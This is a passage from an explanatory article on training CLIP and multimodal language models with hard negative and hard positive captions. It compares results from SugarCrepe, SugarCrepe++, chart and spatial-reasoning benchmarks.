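They then measured how much of NegCLIP's improvement remained. They fine-tuned CLIP on COCO with and without hard negatives, and compared the results on the old kind of test and on SugarCrepe. The hard negatives in each row are of the same kind as the test:

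| Change to the caption | Test | CLIP, not fine-tuned | Fine-tuned without hard negatives | Fine-tuned with hard negatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced words | Old | 75.7% | 77.1% | 94.5% | 95.3% |
| Replaced words | SugarCrepe | 80.8% | 84.8% | 88.3% | 98.7% |
| Swapped words | Old | 71.6% | 68.8% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Swapped words | SugarCrepe | 63.3% | 70.8% | 76.2% | 99.5% |

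Training with hard negatives raised the model's accuracy on the old tests by 17 points for replacements and 26 for swaps, which brought it close to human accuracy. On SugarCrepe the gains were 3.5 and 5.4 points, about a fifth as large. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO added more, 4.0 and 7.6 points, perhaps partly because SugarCrepe uses COCO's images and captions.

Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to spot artifacts of the rules that generated the negatives. The same rules produced the training negatives and the old tests, so a model that learned those artifacts would do well on both. Negation is the most extreme case. After training on captions with an added "no" or "not", a model scored 99.5% on the old negation test, compared with 76.9% for CLIP before any fine-tuning and 61.2% for a version fine-tuned without hard negatives. But the model could have reached that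 score by treating those words as a sign of a wrong caption. SugarCrepe leaves out negation because the words reveal the answer.

### When every change looks wrong

Even a fluent hard negative can teach the wrong lesson if every altered caption in training is incorrect. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, give an example with a photo of brown grass. Each number is the similarity that a model assigned between the photo and a caption:

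| Caption | CLIP | Trained with hard negatives | Trained with hard negatives and hard positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown grass | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| Blue grass | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| Chestnut grass | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

For an image of brown grass, CLIP scored the caption "blue grass" above "brown grass". Training on hard negatives corrected that, but the retrained model scored "chestnut grass", which is also correct, below both. It would still pass a test that compares only "brown" and "blue".

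Kamath and colleagues built a larger test on the same principle. Each of its 56,191 examples has an image, its original caption, a hard negative from an earlier test and a new hard positive. In 27,443 examples, the hard positive replaces a word or phrase with a near-synonym, such as "holding" with "grasping". In the other 28,748, it reorders the caption but keeps the meaning. For the caption "the crouched cat and the open door", the hard negative is "the open cat and the crouched door", and the hard positive is "the open door and the crouched cat".

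A model passes an example only if it scores both correct captions above the wrong one. People passed about 99% of the examples in a sample. Requiring both correct captions to score higher lowered CLIP's accuracy by 14.9 points on replacements and 10.9 on swaps. The seven models fine-tuned on hard negatives dropped by an average of 24.4 points on replacements and 12.5 on swaps. The largest drop was DAC-LLM's on replacements, from 87.6% to 48.9%.

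Part of each drop is simply due to the harder test, since guessing gives 50% with two captions but 33.3% with three. A more informative comparison is how often each correct caption beat the wrong one. Kamath and colleagues don't report this for the hard positive, but it follows from their other figures:

P(positive beats negative) = 2 · P(both beat it) + P(it ranks between them) − P(original beats negative)

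This gives the fourth column below. The last two models in each group are ones that Kamath and colleagues trained themselves.

| Change | Training | Original beats negative | Hard positive beats negative | Both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | CLIP | 61.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| Replacement | DAC-LLM | 87.6% | 50.3% | 48.9% |
| Replacement | Hard negatives | 73.9% | 58.5% | 55.7% |
| Replacement | Hard negatives and positives | 69.0% | 63.9% | 58.0% |
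| Swap | CLIP | 60.5% | 60.4% | 49.6% |
| Swap | DAC-LLM | 72.0% | 71.8% | 61.1% |
| Swap | Hard negatives | 74.3% | 71.8% | 60.5% |
| Swap | Hard negatives and positives | 73.2% | 71.9% | 61.1% |

On replacements, DAC-LLM improved by 26 points at choosing the original caption over the negative, but it did no better than chance at choosing the hard positive over the negative. This fits Kamath and colleagues' explanation that, because every altered caption in training was wrong, a model could reduce the loss by learning to detect alterations, whether or not they changed the meaning.

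The swaps don't show this pattern. In models trained on hard negatives, the hard positive scored higher than the negative about as often as the original caption did, and both did so more often than in plain CLIP. Kamath and colleagues describe these models as oversensitive to both kinds of change, but most of the models' errors on swaps look like ordinary mistakes about which object has which attribute. This may be because neither order of "the crouched cat and the open door" looks more like an unaltered caption.

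The replacement test is also imperfect. More than a fifth of its hard positives change "in" to "within", which produces captions such as "white horse within field". A model might give these a low score because the wording is unusual, although people had no trouble with them.

Fine-tuning on hard negatives can also lower the scores of correct captions. On the replacement test, the original captions scored 0.234 on average with CLIP and 0.160 with DAC-LLM. Developers use such scores to filter web images for training and to judge generated pictures, so a model that ranks captions better could still be worse for those purposes.

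### Training on hard positives

To correct the oversensitivity, Kamath and colleagues had Llama 2 write a hard positive for each of 591,753 COCO captions. With the original captions and one hard negative for each, this made 1,775,259 training examples. Adding the positives raised accuracy on the three-caption replacement test to 58.0%, from 55.7% with hard negatives alone. The model scored the original caption above the negative less often than before, but it scored the hard positive above the negative more often. On swaps, accuracy rose by only 0.6 points.

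A model trained with hard positives but no hard negatives learned the opposite, that changes to a caption never matter. It chose the original caption over a replacement only 58.5% of the time, less often than plain CLIP.

Practice on one kind of change mostly didn't carry over to the other:

| Hard negatives and positives in training | Replacement test | Swap test |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain CLIP) | 46.8% | 49.6% |
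| Swaps only | 51.6% | 61.9% |
| Replacements only | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| Both | 58.0% | 61.1% |

The model trained only on swaps did somewhat better than CLIP on replacements, but ordinary fine-tuning on COCO captions might explain the improvement. Joshi and He found a similar limit with edited text, where training on one kind of edit lowered accuracy on other kinds.

Several of the earlier models had trained on extra correct captions, but these were free descriptions of the image rather than small changes to the original caption. Kamath and colleagues write that such captions made oversensitivity worse, citing two versions of the SVLC method, but their table is less clear. When free paraphrases were added, the negative ranked between the two correct captions in 29.8% of replacement examples, down from 39.9%. But the original caption also ranked above the negative less often, so accuracy with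 all three captions stayed at about 45%.

### Four correct captions for each wrong one

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Peleg, Singh and Hein, 2025) uses free descriptions more successfully. Its method, CLIC, places two unrelated images side by side and gives the pair five captions. The first correct caption joins the opening sentences of the two images' descriptions, and the second reverses their order. Two more use other sentences from the descriptions. The hard negative is the first caption with a word from one sentence swapped with a word of the same kind from the other. If the sentences were "A dog sleeps on a sofa" and "A boat crosses a lake", the negative could be "A boat sleeps on a sofa. A dog crosses a lake."

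The loss has three terms. One is CLIP's usual loss, applied to all four correct captions. Another compares each correct caption with the hard negative alone:

−log [ exp(s⁺) / (exp(s⁺) + exp(s⁻)) ]

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the image's similarities to the two captions. This gives the hard negative an influence that the many easy captions in the batch can't dilute. The third term penalizes any distance between the representations of the first two captions, since changing the order of two independent sentences doesn't change their meaning. Every second training step uses single images and the ordinary loss, so that the model doesn't adapt only to joined pictures. Peleg and colleagues train only the text encoder.

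They evaluate mainly on SugarCrepe++, a 2024 extension of SugarCrepe that adds a second correct caption with different wording. As in Kamath and colleagues' test, both correct captions have to score higher than the wrong one.

| Model | SugarCrepe, replaced | SugarCrepe, swapped | SugarCrepe++, replaced | SugarCrepe++, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 80.0% | 62.7% | 69.5% | 45.7% |
| DAC-LLM | 89.4% | 74.6% | 53.7% | 32.2% |
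| NegCLIP | 85.4% | 76.5% | 70.5% | 56.4% |
| CLIC, trained on COCO | 83.8% | 69.3% | 73.5% | 52.9% |
| CLIC, trained on RedCaps | 84.8% | 72.6% | 76.0% | 61.5% |

DAC-LLM did better than CLIP on SugarCrepe, which has one correct caption per image, and much worse on SugarCrepe++, which has two. CLIC improved on both. When Peleg and colleagues added CLIC's parts one at a time, the hard negative improved results on SugarCrepe but not on SugarCrepe++. Results on SugarCrepe++ rose significantly only after they added the extra correct captions and the loss term that ties the first two correct captions together.

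CLIC and NegCLIP are closer than the last row suggests. Peleg and colleagues state that CLIC is better when both train on COCO, but in the table CLIC scores higher on replacements and lower on swaps, and it averages 63.2% to NegCLIP's 63.5%. CLIC's larger advantage appears with RedCaps, which has more detailed captions, so the data may matter as much as the method.

CLIC also kept most of CLIP's other abilities. Accuracy on ImageNet classification fell from 63.3% to 62.3% with the RedCaps version, while DAC-LLM scored 51.1%. The same training raised the SugarCrepe++ accuracy of CLIPS, a newer and stronger relative of CLIP, from 79.3% to 84.9% for replacements and from 60.6% to 75.1% for swaps.

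However, the text encoder did not get better at recognizing paraphrases from text alone. On the part of SugarCrepe++ that compares captions only with one another, the RedCaps version of CLIC scored 23.1% on swaps, slightly below CLIP's 25.9%. CLIC's negatives can also be absurd, such as a boat sleeping on a sofa, so the model may still be able to identify them during training by their implausible text.

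### Wrong numbers in charts

Effective hard negatives are easier to make when a wrong caption is naturally as plausible as the right one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *On the Perception Bottleneck of VLMs for Chart Understanding*, trained CLIP on captions for charts. One correct caption gives the number of anaemic children in Malawi in 1991 as 76.3%, and its hard negative gives 40.6%. The model can't tell which is right from the wording alone, so it has to read the chart.

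CLIP chose the right caption for a chart 25.5% of the time, compared with 21.3% for guessing. Fine-tuning raised this to 41.5%, and adding hard negatives raised it to 51.4%. The wrong captions in this test came from the same procedure as those in training, but Liu and colleagues also ran a more independent test. They connected the image encoders to language models and trained the language models to answer questions about charts. With the image encoder frozen, the larger of the two systems averaged 53.2% with the original CLIP, 54.8% with the fine-tuned version and 56.0% with the version trained on hard negatives. The smaller system scored 49.4%, 52.0% and 54.1%.

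### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can answer questions about an image in words. In *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Chodavarapu (2026) fine-tuned three of these models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters and dating from 2024 or earlier. They were trained on 1,996 questions about positions, colors, counts and how things are related, each with a correct answer and two hard negatives. For "Where is the person relative to the car?", the correct answer might be "right of" and the hard negatives "left of" and "above".

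The loss uses a score s for each answer, which is the average log-probability of its tokens:

L = −s⁺ + 0.5 · L_margin + 0.3 · L_rank

The first term trains the model to produce the correct answer. L_margin penalizes a wrong answer whose score comes within 0.5 of the correct answer's, and L_rank is the usual classification loss over the three scores.

The first version of this loss mistakenly averaged over the whole input. Because 97% of the positions were image placeholders, the correct and wrong answers got almost identical scores. Training with this version lowered one model's accuracy on an independent counting test from 63.1% to 12.6%, below the 23% expected from guessing. Chodavarapu corrected the loss to score only the answer and reports both versions.

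Like the old caption tests, some of the questions could be answered without seeing the photo. One question about the relationship between a man and his pants has "The pants is wearing the man" as a wrong answer. On 500 questions of this type, six models scored between 66% and 95% when a plain gray image replaced the photo, compared with 33% for random guessing.

For a fairer measure, Chodavarapu used questions about positions from CV-Bench, an independent test with two options per question. Each model answered every question twice, with the options in both orders, because a model that favors the first option can otherwise seem better or worse than it is. The table shows accuracy averaged over both orders and three training runs:

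| Model | Before | Trained on all question types | Positions only | Other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2 | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

If the test had been run only in its original order, LLaVA-1.5's gain from training on all types would have looked twice as large, at 6.7 points, and Idefics2's gain would have nearly disappeared, at 0.8 points.

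Training on positions therefore helped all three models with positions, and it helped LLaVA-NeXT a great deal. The gains depended on the image, since LLaVA-NeXT stayed close to guessing without it. But they carried over only slightly to judging statements about positions as true or false, where the best improvement was about 3 points.

Chodavarapu also tested whether the two LLaVA models had learned about positions or only about particular words. Chodavarapu trained one version of LLaVA-NeXT only on questions whose correct answer was "left" or "right", so "above" and "below" appeared only as wrong answers. On CV-Bench questions about above and below, its accuracy still rose from 65.4% to 78.8%, about two thirds of the gain from training on all positions. But on Chodavarapu's own test, its accuracy on such questions fell from 46.3% to 41.5%. This may be because the wrong options there often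 include "left" or "right", so a model that had learned to reject "above" and "below" would choose one of those. On CV-Bench both options are vertical, so rejecting both words wouldn't help the model choose between them. The drop could also be chance, since Chodavarapu's test had only 41 questions about above and below.

The hard negatives may have contributed little. On LLaVA-1.5, training on the correct answers alone gave 51.3% on Chodavarapu's test, and the full loss, which adds the hard negatives, gave 51.5%. Both losses also made the model answer "yes" too often when asked whether an object was present. The comparison used one run of each version, and only on the model that gained least from training, so it is unclear whether LLaVA-NeXT's 23-point improvement required hard negatives or only practice on questions about positions.
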